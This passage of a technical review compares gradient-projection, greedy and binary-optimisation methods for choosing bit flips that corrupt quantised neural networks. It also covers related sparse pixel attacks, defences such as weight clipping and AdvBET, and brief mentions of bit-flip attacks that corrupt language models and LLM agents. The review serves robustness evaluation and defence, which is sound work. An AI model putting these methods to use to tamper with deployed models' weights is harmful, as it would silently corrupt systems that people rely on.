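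The attack on weights borrows the idea of keeping a fixed number of large changes and undoing the rest completely. The second step of its rule is specific to bits, because a pixel can take any colour and so needs only clipping. The attack on weights also changes a much smaller proportion of its target. Its 320 flips affect about 0.006% of the weights in the CIFAR-10 network, while changing 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image alters about 2% of them.

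Croce and Hein's attack, PGD₀, adds each gradient to the projected image, so a pixel outside the top k loses all the change it had accumulated. The attack on weights keeps accumulated changes in the floating-point copy.

PGD₀ worked well in some of Croce and Hein's tests. When it could change 10 pixels, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only 7.0% of the images correctly. Their other attack, CornerSearch, lowered this to 2.2% but is much slower. It tries extreme colours at each pixel in turn, then tests random combinations of the most effective changes, without using gradients.

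Croce and Hein also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had been trained to withstand small changes to every pixel, allowing each attack to change 15 pixels. The network still classified 60.0% of the images correctly under PGD₀ but none under CornerSearch, so a test with PGD₀ alone would have made it seem fairly robust.

### Later attacks on a few pixels

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses neither gradients nor projection. It starts by setting k randomly chosen pixels to extreme colours. It then repeatedly swaps some of them for others at random, keeping a swap only if it brings the network closer to a mistake. Every candidate has k changed pixels, so no projection is needed.

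Allowed to change 50 of an ImageNet picture's 50,176 pixels, Sparse-RS raised the error of one standard network to 98.2% and of another to 95.8%. PGD₀, with full access to the gradients, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. Croce and colleagues think projected gradient methods are weak here because the permitted set is discrete and therefore unsuited to continuous optimisation.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) keeps the gradient and the top-k selection but ranks pixels differently. In PGD₀, a pixel's change sets its new colour, and the size of that change determines whether it is kept. Sparse-PGD gives each pixel a separate score, updates the colours and scores with their own gradients, and changes the pixels with the highest scores. The selection can get stuck because a small update to the scores usually leaves the same pixels on top. If the selection stays the same for three iterations and the network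 still classifies the image correctly, the attack draws new scores at random.

One version of Sparse-PGD updates the colours of all the pixels, including those not currently selected. Similarly, the attack on weights updates every weight in its floating-point copy. Zhong and Liu found that updating every pixel explores more widely, while updating only the selected pixels makes better use of a promising selection, so they run both versions.

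The number of changed pixels does not have to be fixed in advance. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, look for the fewest changes that will fool the network. A count of changes has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth approximation:

Σ δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ)

δ_i is the change in one input value and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. At each iteration the attack also removes all changes below a threshold. It raises the threshold when the network is wrong and lowers it otherwise.

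Choosing which pixels to change remains difficult. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied training against single-gradient-step attacks and found that these attacks choose poor locations. They also found that the loss is more uneven under a limit on the number of changed pixels than under the usual limits on the size of the change.

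The most recent of these attacks, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), combines the two approaches. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes it as a random search in which the gradient makes some swaps more likely than others, but only a measured improvement leads to a swap being kept. The paper includes a comparison on nine CIFAR-10 networks, all trained to resist other kinds of image attack, with 20 pixels to change and 10,000 iterations or queries:

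| Attack | How it chooses pixels | Images still classified correctly, lowest to highest of the nine networks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | Largest changes after a gradient step | 15.1% to 29.5% |
| Sparse-RS | Random swaps, kept if they help | 5.8% to 18.2% |
| Sparse-PGD, updating selected pixels only | Highest learned scores | 6.3% to 15.4% |
| σ-zero | Changes above an adaptive threshold | 18.8% to 37.1% |
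| GRS | Swaps guided by the gradient, kept if they help | 3.1% to 11.8% |

σ-zero comes out worst, although Cinà and colleagues found that it outperformed every sparse attack they compared it with. Part of the reason may be that it minimises the number of changes, while the other attacks try to make the best use of exactly 20 pixels.

PGD₀ does worse than Sparse-RS, Sparse-PGD and GRS on all nine networks. This gives some reason to doubt that a gradient step followed by a top-k projection will find the worst set of bit flips. The evidence is indirect because Stutz and colleagues' attack has a different second step, keeps a memory of earlier gradients, and changes weights that affect every image.

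*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also reports that, on the same nine networks, the effect the gradient predicted for changing a single pixel correlated only weakly with the actual effect (0.10 to 0.28). The direction of the gradient was more useful than its size. Of the eight extreme colours a pixel can take, the one the gradient favoured was the best in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

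When GRS accepted every swap instead of only those that helped, the share of images that survived the attack rose by 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points. Stutz and colleagues' attack also continues from each new projection whether or not the loss has risen, though it returns the best iteration at the end. It relies on the size of the gradient, because projection keeps the weights that accumulate the largest updates.

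## How normalisation, momentum, restarts and search scope affect attack strength

Gradient size varies between layers and iterations, so raw gradients are an awkward basis for choosing which changes projection keeps. Stutz and colleagues therefore rescale the gradient and add momentum, two techniques from attacks on images, and run the attack many times from random starting points. Even so, with the same network and flip budget, some runs ruin the network's accuracy and others barely affect it.

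### Scaling each layer's gradient

Before each update, the attack divides every layer's gradient by its largest absolute entry:

Δ̂^(t,l) = Δ^(t,l) / ‖Δ^(t,l)‖_∞

- Δ^(t,l) is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer l at iteration t.
- ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute value among its entries.
- Δ̂^(t,l) is the rescaled gradient, which the attack multiplies by the step size γ and adds to the floating-point copy.

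The biases of a layer count as a separate layer.

Suppose one layer has two weights with gradient entries of 0.004 and −0.001, and another has two with entries of 0.00002 and 0.00001. The step size is 1 and the quantisation step is 0.001 in both layers. Without rescaling, the weights in the first layer move by four quantisation steps and one quantisation step. In the second layer, the weight with the larger entry moves by only a fiftieth of a quantisation step, so it would need about 25 iterations to round to a different integer. Dividing each layer's entries by the largest absolute value in that layer gives 1 and −0.25 in the first layer, and 1 and 0.5 in the second. The ε changes that projection keeps can then come from either layer.

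Rescaling preserves the signs and relative sizes of the gradient entries within each layer but removes the differences in scale between layers. In the example, by the raw gradient, a small change to the first layer's leading weight would affect the loss 200 times as much as the same change to the second layer's. After rescaling, the two weights rank equally.

The image attack of Mądry and colleagues keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. That would not work well here, because every weight with a non-zero gradient would move by the same amount in the first update, and projection would have little basis for choosing 320 of the 5.5 million.

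Rescaling also evens out the updates over time. A network that is confident and correct has a small loss and a small gradient, but both can become very large after a few harmful flips. A fixed step size applied to the raw gradient could be too small at the start of a run and too large later.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, noticed the same variation between iterations when attacking images. They divide the gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries and remark that any other measure of its size would also work. The choice matters more for bit flips, because projection compares weights from different layers. Dividing each layer's gradient by this sum would shrink the entries of a layer with a million weights far more than those of a layer with a thousand.

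### Momentum

Momentum makes each update depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Dong and colleagues define it for images as

g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇ₓJ(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_t, y)‖₁

- g_t is a running total of past gradients, which starts at zero.
- μ is the decay factor, which sets how quickly old gradients fade. If it is 0, there is no momentum.
- J is the loss, x_t is the altered image after t iterations, and y is its true label.
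- ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries.

The attack then moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign of g_(t+1).

Stutz and colleagues use a decay factor of 0.9. If a weight's rescaled gradient is 1 at every iteration, its running total approaches 10. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the total eventually alternates between about 0.53 and −0.53, so a consistent gradient builds a total about 19 times as large as an alternating one.

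The floating-point copy also accumulates past gradients, but only as the distance they have moved each weight. Momentum keeps a weight moving in its earlier direction for a while after the gradient changes. If the running total has reached 10 and the gradient switches from 1 to −1, the total takes seven iterations to change sign. In that time the search may cross a small dip in the loss that would otherwise have turned it back. Dong and colleagues say they use momentum partly for this reason and partly because it makes updates steadier.

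In their own results, momentum helped mainly when images altered to fool one classifier were tried on another. With full access to the classifier Inception v3, the attack succeeded every time with or without momentum. When they tried the same altered images on Inception v4, momentum raised the success rate from 22.8% to 48.8%. Momentum is still the basis of a family of image attacks, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) improves how well several of them transfer between models.

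An attacker with full access to a network does not need the bit flips to work on a second network, so these results are only weak evidence that momentum will help. The direct evidence is two sets of curves from Stutz and colleagues, which plot the loss and error over the iterations of an attack. One set is for the main CIFAR-10 network, with weights clipped at 0.05 and a budget of 640 flips. The other is for a version with half as many channels in each layer, the same clipping and a budget of 320 flips.

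They conclude from the first set that normalisation and momentum are "essential for the untargeted attack to be successful", and the second set also indicates that the two make it more effective. Even with both, the untargeted attack easily gets stuck at a poor solution if the step size is unsuitable, while the targeted attack rarely gets stuck.

These curves cover two networks, both with clipped weights, and show error on the same 100 images that the attack used in its search. Stutz and colleagues do not report a full factorial test, which would run every combination of normalisation, momentum and step size on every network. Normalisation and momentum are also not always enough. Five of the ten untargeted runs on all layers of the undefended network used momentum, yet none of the ten raised the error above 8.54%.

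### The starting point and the best iteration

Each run starts by flipping k random bits, where k is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to ε. Stutz and colleagues found it unsatisfactory to start every run at either extreme, because the loss is close to zero with no flips and the attack has difficulties in its first few iterations with all ε flips in place.

They do not explain those difficulties. One possible cause is that random flips already fill the budget, so a useful flip can enter only by replacing one of them. Randomly flipping a sign bit makes a large change, so projection ranks it highly whether or not it does any damage.

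Random flips are less certain to solve the problem of the low loss. About 22,000 of them barely affect a network with robust quantisation, so a few hundred spread over all its layers should make hardly any difference. They would matter more in a search confined to one small layer, if they fell within that layer.

Random starts also keep restarts with the same settings from repeating the previous run, because the batch of images stays the same and no other step in the loop is random.

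Keeping the iteration with the highest loss on the 100-image batch adds almost no computation, because the attack already computes that loss when it computes each gradient. But it does not help if the run never finds a damaging set of flips. Another iteration may also cause more mistakes on the 9,000 images used for evaluation, because the choice is based only on the batch.

### How the 80 restarts were divided

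An attack that improves one set of flips step by step depends on its early choices, and a bad start can trap it. Croce and Hein avoided this in CornerSearch, their slower attack on pixels, by drawing each combination of pixels independently of the previous ones. Restarts give a gradient attack some of the same protection. If one run has probability q of finding a damaging set, then n independent runs find at least one with probability

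1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 10%, five runs succeed 41% of the time and ten runs 65%.

For each network and flip budget, Stutz and colleagues divided the 80 restarts among five choices of layers:

| Layers open to attack | Untargeted, with momentum | Untargeted, without momentum | Targeted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Final layer only | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| First convolutional layer only | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
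| Final and first convolutional layers | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| All layers except those two | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and the first convolutional layer works directly on the image. The final layer, which Stutz and colleagues call the logit layer, produces one score for each label.

The 80 runs include few repeats of the same attack. The ten targeted runs in each row aim at ten different labels, so each combination of label and layers gets only one random starting point. The untargeted attack runs five times for each choice of layers, or ten times when it can search all layers. Since the attack is so sensitive to its settings, a second run for a particular label might do noticeably better.

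Computing time does not seem to be the obstacle. Each iteration takes 0.15 to 0.2 seconds regardless of the flip budget, so 80 runs of 100 iterations take 20 to 27 minutes.

### Results for different layers

The next table breaks down the results for the main CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 320 flips. Each figure is the highest robust test error among the runs of that kind. The three networks are the same ones used in the earlier comparison of untargeted and targeted attacks.

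| Layers open to attack | Objective | Undefended | Clipped at 0.05 | Clipped, with AdvBET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | Untargeted | 8.54% | 24.04% | 10.01% |
| All layers | Targeted | 91.18% | 35.20% | 20.20% |
| Final layer only | Untargeted | 90.68% | 23.67% | 25.70% |
| Final layer only | Targeted | 91.18% | 35.86% | 26.22% |
| First convolutional layer only | Untargeted | 86.28% | 52.57% | 8.84% |
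| First convolutional layer only | Targeted | 89.06% | 60.76% | 12.33% |
| Final and first convolutional layers | Untargeted | 90.68% | 25.27% | 8.91% |
| Final and first convolutional layers | Targeted | 91.18% | 35.86% | 25.47% |
| All layers except those two | Untargeted | 6.73% | 5.80% | 5.82% |
| All layers except those two | Targeted | 7.46% | 5.61% | 6.18% |

On the clipped network, the targeted attack reached 35.20% when it could change any layer and 60.76% when it could change only the first convolutional layer. Flips confined to the first layer are also allowed when the attack can change any layer, so the worst case over all layers is at least 60.76%. The search over all layers fell short of that worst case by more than 25 percentage points.

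The number of runs does not explain the difference. Both targeted figures are the highest of ten runs. The untargeted search reached 24.04% in ten runs over all layers and 52.57% in five runs over the first layer.

The attack maximises the loss on 100 images, whereas the table gives the error on 9,000, so the search over all layers might have reached a higher loss while causing fewer mistakes. Its weaker result would then be partly due to the objective rather than the optimiser, but an evaluation that relied on this search would be wrong by just as much.

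The search over two layers failed in the same way. It could have used any of the flips found in the first convolutional layer, yet its targeted runs reached only 35.86%, the same as for the final layer alone. Perhaps nearly all its flips were in the final layer. On the AdvBET network, the untargeted attack reached 25.70% in the final layer but only 8.91% when it could also flip bits in the first convolutional layer.

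A narrow search can do better partly because it has far fewer combinations to consider. Excluding biases, the first convolutional layer has 1,728 weights, about 0.03% of the network. There are roughly 10⁶⁵⁰ ways to place up to 320 flips in this layer, compared with 10¹⁷⁸¹ in the whole network. Restricting the attack to this layer also means that all 320 flips can only be used there, enough to change almost a fifth of its weights.

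Normalisation may also contribute to the problem. It scales the largest gradient entry in every layer to 1, which removes direct information about which layers' flips do more damage. A search over the whole network may therefore spread its budget over many layers when concentrating on one would be more harmful. Stutz and colleagues do not report which layers the flips were in, so their results cannot confirm this.

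### The same failure in other networks

Stutz and colleagues give similar breakdowns for several other networks. The most extreme case is an undefended network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The highest error was 0.51% when the attack searched all layers, barely above the 0.37% without flips, but 91.08% when it searched only the final layer. Someone who ran only the all-layer search would have concluded that the network was almost immune to bit flips.

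(The paper is inconsistent about the budget in this experiment. The breakdown by layer puts it at 160 flips, but another table lists the same scores for the clipped network under 80.)

The next table compares the searches on five networks. The first row is for MNIST, and the others are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 320 flips.

| Network | Highest error with all layers open | Highest error with some layers closed | Layers open in the more damaging search |
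|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 0.51% | 91.08% | Final |
| ResNet-20, clipped | 35.57% | 64.72% | Final and first convolutional |
| Main network, clipped | 35.20% | 60.76% | First convolutional |
| Small network with the MNIST design, clipped | 70.16% | 75.40% | Final |
| Main network with half the channels, clipped | 82.60% | 82.80% | Final |

The searches that excluded some layers had 60 runs in total and the search over all layers had 20, so small differences mean little. There is practically no difference in the last row. The network in that row has about 1.3 million weights, compared with 5.5 million in the main one, which may make it easier to search all of them. But the MNIST network is even smaller, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

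Targeted attacks were more successful than untargeted ones in most of Stutz and colleagues' results, though not in all cases, as they write. In the first convolutional layer of the clipped network with half the channels, the untargeted attack reached 64.96% and the targeted attack 62.26%. In the final layer of the clipped MNIST network, the untargeted attack reached 10.77% and the targeted attack 0.72%. Running only the targeted attack to save time would sometimes have missed the more damaging flips.

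They also observe that attacking only the layers between the first and the last gains little. On the main network, that search never raised the error above 7.46%. However, the optimiser is known to miss damaging flips, and these layers contain more than 99.9% of the weights. On the undefended network with half the channels, the untargeted attack reached 53.96% using only these layers, but only 46.96% when it could also search the first and last layers, which are the two most vulnerable. The middle layers of the main network may be hard to damage, or the attack may be bad at searching them.

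### Interpreting a low score

Because the score is only a lower bound on the worst case, a low score does not prove that a network is robust. The choice of runs can also distort comparisons between networks. If Stutz and colleagues had only attacked all layers at once, the clipped network would have scored 35.20% and the AdvBET network 20.20%, a difference of 15 percentage points. With all 80 restarts, the scores are 60.76% and 26.22%, a difference of 34.54 points, so the weaker evaluation would have understated AdvBET's benefit over clipping.

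This problem had already appeared in research on image attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify badly tuned attacks as a frequent reason that defences appear stronger than they are. They modified projected gradient attacks to avoid failures caused by the step size and the objective, and combined them with two attacks of other kinds. They tested the combination on more than 50 published models, and all but one were less accurate under attack than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10%.

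Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) classify how gradient attacks fail and propose six indicators that detect these failures automatically in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. Comparing results across layers gives a similar check on bit-flip attacks. If a search over several layers scores lower than a search over only some of them, the wider search has missed a stronger set of flips. A wider search that passes this check may still have failed, since both searches may have missed the most damaging flips.

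Resistance to one attack may also be a poor predictor of resistance to others. Zhong and Liu report that image classifiers trained against PGD₀, the pixel attack with a similar projection, have poor robustness against stronger attacks on a few pixels. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) modelled memory with very few vulnerable bits. In this setting, three earlier attacks never succeeded against any of six networks, while the paper's new attack succeeded in up to 84% of runs.

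## Comparison with greedy search and binary optimisation

Projection is one of several ways to choose bits under a limit on flips. BFA builds its set of flips gradually, testing candidates on the network before keeping any. *T-BFA* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2020) gave the same search new objectives that push the network towards assigning images a chosen label. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced TA-LBF, which treats each bit as an unknown that must equal 0 or 1 and solves for all of them together.

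These attacks also have different purposes, so their scores are not directly comparable:

| Attack | Intended damage | Number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| BFA | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing | As few as possible |
| T-BFA | Images from chosen classes get one chosen label | As few as possible |
| TA-LBF | One chosen image gets a chosen label, and other images keep theirs | At most k |
| Projected-gradient attack | As many mistakes as possible | At most ε |

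The highest error an attacker could cause with each number of flips can be plotted as a curve. Minimising flips means finding where the curve first reaches about 90%, while maximising damage means finding its height at a fixed budget. A search finds only points on or below the curve, and a method built for one goal may be poor at the other. The projected-gradient attack does not favour using fewer flips than its budget allows, so finding the minimum would mean repeating it with many budgets. BFA gives a result at every stage of its search, but it adds only flips that look useful at that stage.

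### Greedy search within and across layers

BFA starts each iteration by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each bit, rather than each weight. For a bit at position k below the sign bit, this is

∂L/∂b_k = 2^k · Δ · ∂L/∂w

For the sign bit, the factor 2^k becomes −2^(m−1).

For example, a weight stored as 50 has the bits 00110010. If its gradient is −2, lowering the weight raises the loss. With a quantisation step of 0.001, the gradient is 0.256 for the sign bit and −0.128 for the bit below it. BFA changes a 0 to a 1 only if the bit's gradient is positive, and a 1 to a 0 only if it is negative. Both of these bits are 0, so BFA could flip the sign bit but not the one below it.

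All the weights in a layer share the same step Δ, so the sign bit of the weight with the largest gradient always ranks first in its layer. For each layer in turn, BFA flips the top-ranked bit, measures the loss, and restores the bit. It then makes the flip that produced the highest loss permanent and computes a new gradient. The projected-gradient attack does not compare layers by measured loss.

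Using greedy search, Rakin and colleagues found 13 bit flips that reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

T-BFA keeps the two-stage search and makes one flip per iteration, but minimises a loss instead of maximising one. One version sends every image to the chosen label, the same objective as the targeted projected-gradient attack. Another redirects a single class without constraining the rest. The third redirects a single class but also aims to preserve the correct labels of all other classes. In one ImageNet test, 27 flips made a ResNet-18 label every hen as a goose, while the network's overall accuracy was still 59.35%.

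### Bits as unknowns

TA-LBF has a narrower goal, to change the label of one image and leave the others alone. In outline, the problem is

minimise over b̂: L₁(b̂) + λ · L₂(b̂)

subject to: every entry of b̂ is 0 or 1, and ‖b − b̂‖² ≤ k

- b is the list of original bits, and b̂ is the altered list.
- L₁ falls to zero once the chosen label's score is high enough and the true label's score is low enough.
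- L₂ is the cross-entropy loss on some other images, which should keep their labels.
- λ sets the balance between the two.
- k is the largest number of flips.

Writing the problem in bits removes the mismatch between numerical distance and Hamming distance, because the squared distance between two lists of zeros and ones equals the number of entries that differ.

Gradient descent still produces fractions, but each bit must be 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues replace this requirement with two continuous constraints. With two bits, the permitted points are the four corners of a square. A circle through those corners meets the square nowhere else, so a point that lies both in the square and on the circle must be a corner. The same holds for a cube and a sphere in any number of dimensions. The solver, ADMM, keeps one copy of the bits inside the cube and another on the sphere, and gradually makes the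 two copies agree while lowering the loss. Projecting onto the cube only requires clipping, and projecting onto the sphere only requires rescaling.

Bai and colleagues contrast this with the heuristic searches in BFA and T-BFA. Their method also has no guarantee of convergence, because it solves one of its inner problems only approximately, but it converged well in their experiments.

Bai and colleagues compared TA-LBF with T-BFA by attacking 1,000 images from each dataset, one at a time. On an 8-bit ResNet for CIFAR-10, TA-LBF succeeded every time with an average of 5.57 flips, while T-BFA succeeded 98.7% of the time with 9.91. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where TA-LBF again succeeded every time, with 7.37 flips, and T-BFA succeeded 79.3% of the time, with 24.57. The task suited TA-LBF because T-BFA was built to redirect whole classes. Bai and colleagues also tuned λ and k.

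TA-LBF's problem is easier than the projected-gradient attack's in one important respect, because it changes only the final-layer weights that feed the scores of two labels (8,192 bits in a ResNet-18). Those scores are linear in the bits, so flips do not interact in their effect on a score. Both parts of the loss are convex if the bits can take fractional values, so the only non-convexity comes from requiring each bit to be 0 or 1. TA-LBF's success is therefore weak evidence about continuous optimisation over a whole network, where flips in different layers do interact.

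Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, extended the method to optimise bits and continuous variables together, so an attacker can choose the flips while designing a pattern to add to images. On an 8-bit ResNet-18, an average of 3.4 flips made the model assign the attacker's chosen label to 95.63% of the images with such a pattern.

### BFA against the projected-gradient attack

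Stutz and colleagues describe their attack as "more effective and efficient compared to BFA". To test this, they ran the official BFA code five times on each network, allowing five flips per iteration. The next table compares the highest error BFA caused on CIFAR-10 with the highest from 80 runs of their own attack.

| Network | Flip budget | BFA | Projected-gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 160 | 34.42% | 91.18% |
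| Undefended | 320 | 89.01% | 91.18% |
| Undefended | 640 | 90.10% | 91.18% |
| Clipped at 0.05 | 160 | 14.84% | 20.48% |
| Clipped at 0.05 | 320 | 24.96% | 60.76% |
| Clipped at 0.05 | 640 | 49.56% | 83.93% |
| Clipped, with AdvBET | 160 | 13.72% | 15.20% |
| Clipped, with AdvBET | 320 | 15.53% | 26.22% |
| Clipped, with AdvBET | 640 | 25.91% | 77.43% |

The projected-gradient attack has the higher score in all nine rows. On the undefended network with 320 flips, the difference means little because both attacks have reduced the network to guessing. With 160 flips, the difference is almost 57 percentage points. The projected-gradient attack also did better at BFA's own task on this network, because it brought accuracy below 11% with 160 flips, while BFA needed between 160 and 320.

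BFA needed many more flips here than the 13 that were enough for a ResNet-18, and the type of normalisation layer seems to be a large part of the reason. The networks in the table use group normalisation, which rescales intermediate values using statistics from the image being classified, whereas Rakin and colleagues attacked networks with batch normalisation, which uses statistics gathered during training. When Stutz and colleagues trained a clipped network with batch normalisation, BFA raised its error to 89.48% with 160 flips, against 14.84% for the version with group normalisation. BFA did not flip any bits in the normalisation parameters, so damage to those parameters does not explain the difference. Networks with batch normalisation were also more vulnerable to random flips.

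### How fair the comparison was

The comparison is unbalanced because BFA had five runs against eighty. Repeated runs may also have helped BFA less, because it has no random starting point. In the original BFA experiments, repeated trials used different images for the search. If all five runs here used the same 100 images, the last four may have added little.

The 80 runs also covered different objectives and different choices of layers, whereas BFA ran only in its untargeted form and could search every layer. The closest match is the untargeted projected-gradient attack on all layers, which had ten runs. With a budget of 320 flips, the results were:

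| Network | BFA, 5 runs | Projected-gradient attack, untargeted, all layers, 10 runs | Projected-gradient attack, targeted, all layers, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 89.01% | 8.54% | 91.18% |
| Clipped at 0.05 | 24.96% | 24.04% | 35.20% |
| Clipped, with AdvBET | 15.53% | 10.01% | 20.20% |

BFA did better than its closest match on all three networks, with half as many runs. The margin was less than a percentage point on the clipped network but more than 80 points on the undefended one. The projected-gradient attack did better than BFA on all three networks when it targeted a single label.

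Much of the advantage therefore comes from the change of objective, which greedy search can also use. T-BFA did so in 2020, so it is the natural comparison for the targeted attack, but the BFA scores here all come from the untargeted version. Stutz and colleagues observed that even untargeted BFA tends to end up making the network predict one label for every image. A version that optimised for this from the start might well need fewer flips.

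The choice of layer also mattered. On the clipped network, five untargeted runs confined to the first convolutional layer reached 52.57%, more than twice BFA's score from the same number of runs. BFA's search included those bits but did not select them, so extra restarts cannot fully explain its lower scores. However, this approach requires knowing which layer to search. Stutz and colleagues found it by trying several, and they could have confined BFA to the same layers.

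Making five flips per iteration may have affected BFA's scores. Rakin and colleagues normally make one flip per iteration and then recompute the gradient. With five, BFA chooses them all from one layer using a single gradient, so it cannot adjust the later flips to the effects of the earlier ones. Making one flip at a time would have taken about five times as long, but might have done more damage.

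Quantisation may also complicate the comparison. BFA's original experiments used signed integers and a range centred on zero, unlike robust quantisation. If the official code kept its own scheme, the two attacks flipped bits in differently stored weights. It is hard to say which attack this would have favoured. With weights rounded down in both cases, Stutz and colleagues found the signed scheme more vulnerable than the unsigned one to random flips in 0.5% of the bits. At 0.05%, the signed scheme was less vulnerable, with 5.51% error against 6.97% for the unsigned one.

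The 80 runs are the better test for someone evaluating a network, because they found more damaging flips and so give a higher lower bound on the worst-case damage. They do not show that gradient steps and projection search better than greedy selection. Showing that would require running both methods with the same objective, layers and computing time.

### Running time

The efficiency claim is better supported. Stutz and colleagues report 1 to 2 seconds per iteration for BFA and 0.15 to 0.2 seconds for their projected-gradient attack. BFA is slower because it measures the loss once for every layer before each permanent change. It also needs more iterations as the budget grows, while the projected-gradient attack takes 100 iterations for any budget.

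With 320 flips, a BFA run takes 64 iterations, or roughly 1 to 2 minutes. A projected-gradient run takes 15 to 20 seconds. This speed advantage disappears for small budgets because BFA needs only ten iterations for 50 flips and finishes in 10 to 20 seconds.

The total running time depends on the number of runs. Five BFA runs take about 5 to 11 minutes, less than half the time for all 80 runs of the projected-gradient attack. A single BFA run with 640 flips also produces the results for 160 and 320 flips, whereas the projected-gradient attack needs separate runs for each budget. The ten targeted runs on all layers are the best evidence for the claim, since they beat BFA on all three networks and would take about three minutes in total.

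Speed matters most if the attack has to run during training. Ten projected-gradient iterations take about 2 seconds at the reported rate, while BFA would need 32 to 64 seconds to choose 160 flips. Running BFA for every batch would be impractical, and Stutz and colleagues call it unfit for use in training.

### Search methods since 2025

Recent attacks often target language models, and many still search greedily. *SilentStriker* (2025) tries flips in one module at a time and selects the module where they have the most effect, much as BFA does with layers. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) searches greedily within a fixed flip budget, starting with the weights that have large gradients. Greedy methods can therefore be used either to minimise the number of flips or to maximise the effect of a fixed number.

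Greedy search does not need a gradient if the model is small enough. *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning* (2026) attacks an 8-bit hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, by trying every candidate flip and keeping the flip that lowers accuracy most.

Greedy search can miss flips that work well only together. Suppose flip A raises the loss by 0.1 on its own, B also by 0.1, and C by 0.5, but A and B together raise it by 3. A greedy search limited to two flips picks C first, so it cannot choose both A and B. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) raises this objection and uses a genetic algorithm instead. The method shortlists bits by gradient, then repeatedly combines and alters sets of flips, keeping the most successful sets.

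*BitHydra* (2025) also provides some newer evidence for binary optimisation. This attack makes language models produce longer and so more expensive answers, and it uses the same kind of solver as TA-LBF. It needed substantially fewer flips than a simple gradient ranking to achieve the same effect. That ranking is a weaker baseline than BFA or the projected-gradient attack, because it selects bits by gradient size alone and does not test their combined effect.

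*SBFA* (2025) reimplements BFA for language models and compares the two attacks more directly. On Qwen-1.8B with floating-point weights, SBFA reduced accuracy to zero with one flip, while BFA needed up to 13 when it had to keep altered weights within their normal range.

None of these attacks takes gradient steps and projects the result onto a Hamming-distance limit. In November 2026, Abumandour and colleagues compared their attack with ten earlier ones in a table that includes BFA and TA-LBF but not the projected-gradient attack. BFA was also one of the three attacks they ran as baselines. Attacks still commonly use gradients to rank candidates, but few seem to have used the projection.

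Memory use may be one reason. For a language model with 8 billion weights, the floating-point copy alone would take 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, and momentum would take another 32. A running time that does not depend on the flip budget is also less of an advantage if a few flips can ruin the model.

### Exact answers for small networks

All these searches can miss damaging flips. The verifier from Zhang and colleagues either proves a small network safe or finds a damaging flip.

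The verifier begins with a quick, cautious calculation that lets a weight vary over a range containing all its possible altered values, rather than testing each one. For example, one flip can change a weight stored as 50 to a value as low as −78 or as high as 114. The verifier works out how far each neuron's output could move over this range, and whether the correct label would still have the highest score. If so, every flip in that weight is safe. If not, the range may have been too wide, so the verifier divides it and tries again. It passes any remaining cases to a slower, exact solver.

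For six 8-bit networks trained on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues asked whether any single flip, anywhere in the network, could change the label of a given image. They tested 20 images on each:

| Hidden layers × neurons in each | Parameters | Images proved safe | Images with a damaging flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 8,280 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 26,620 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 × 50 | 47,360 | 20 | 0 |
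| 5 × 10 | 8,500 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 28,480 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 52,460 | 0 | 20 |

The largest of these networks was vulnerable on every image, even though the quick calculation had proved 99.9% of its parameters safe on average. A random sample of its bits would probably have missed this vulnerability.

Extending such proofs to several weights is hard because there are so many combinations to check. The smallest network has about 34 million pairs of parameters. The quick calculation took about 30 seconds to check its parameters one at a time, so checking every pair at the same speed would take about 35 hours. The CIFAR-10 network has about 1.5 × 10¹³ pairs, and a budget of 320 flips allows far larger combinations. Zhang and colleagues leave handling multiple parameters efficiently to future work.

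Exact results, even on small networks, could show how often a search misses a damaging flip. Zhang and colleagues compare their verifier with a slower verification method rather than with attacks, so their results do not show how close BFA or the projected-gradient attack comes to the worst case.

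## Using the attack to train more robust networks

AdvBET requires running the attack inside the training loop, which is possible because the attack takes only seconds. Stutz and colleagues compare AdvBET with two simpler defences, weight clipping and training on random flips, and find that these provide much of the benefit.

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. AdvBET looks for weights whose loss stays low even after an attacker has made the most harmful flips:

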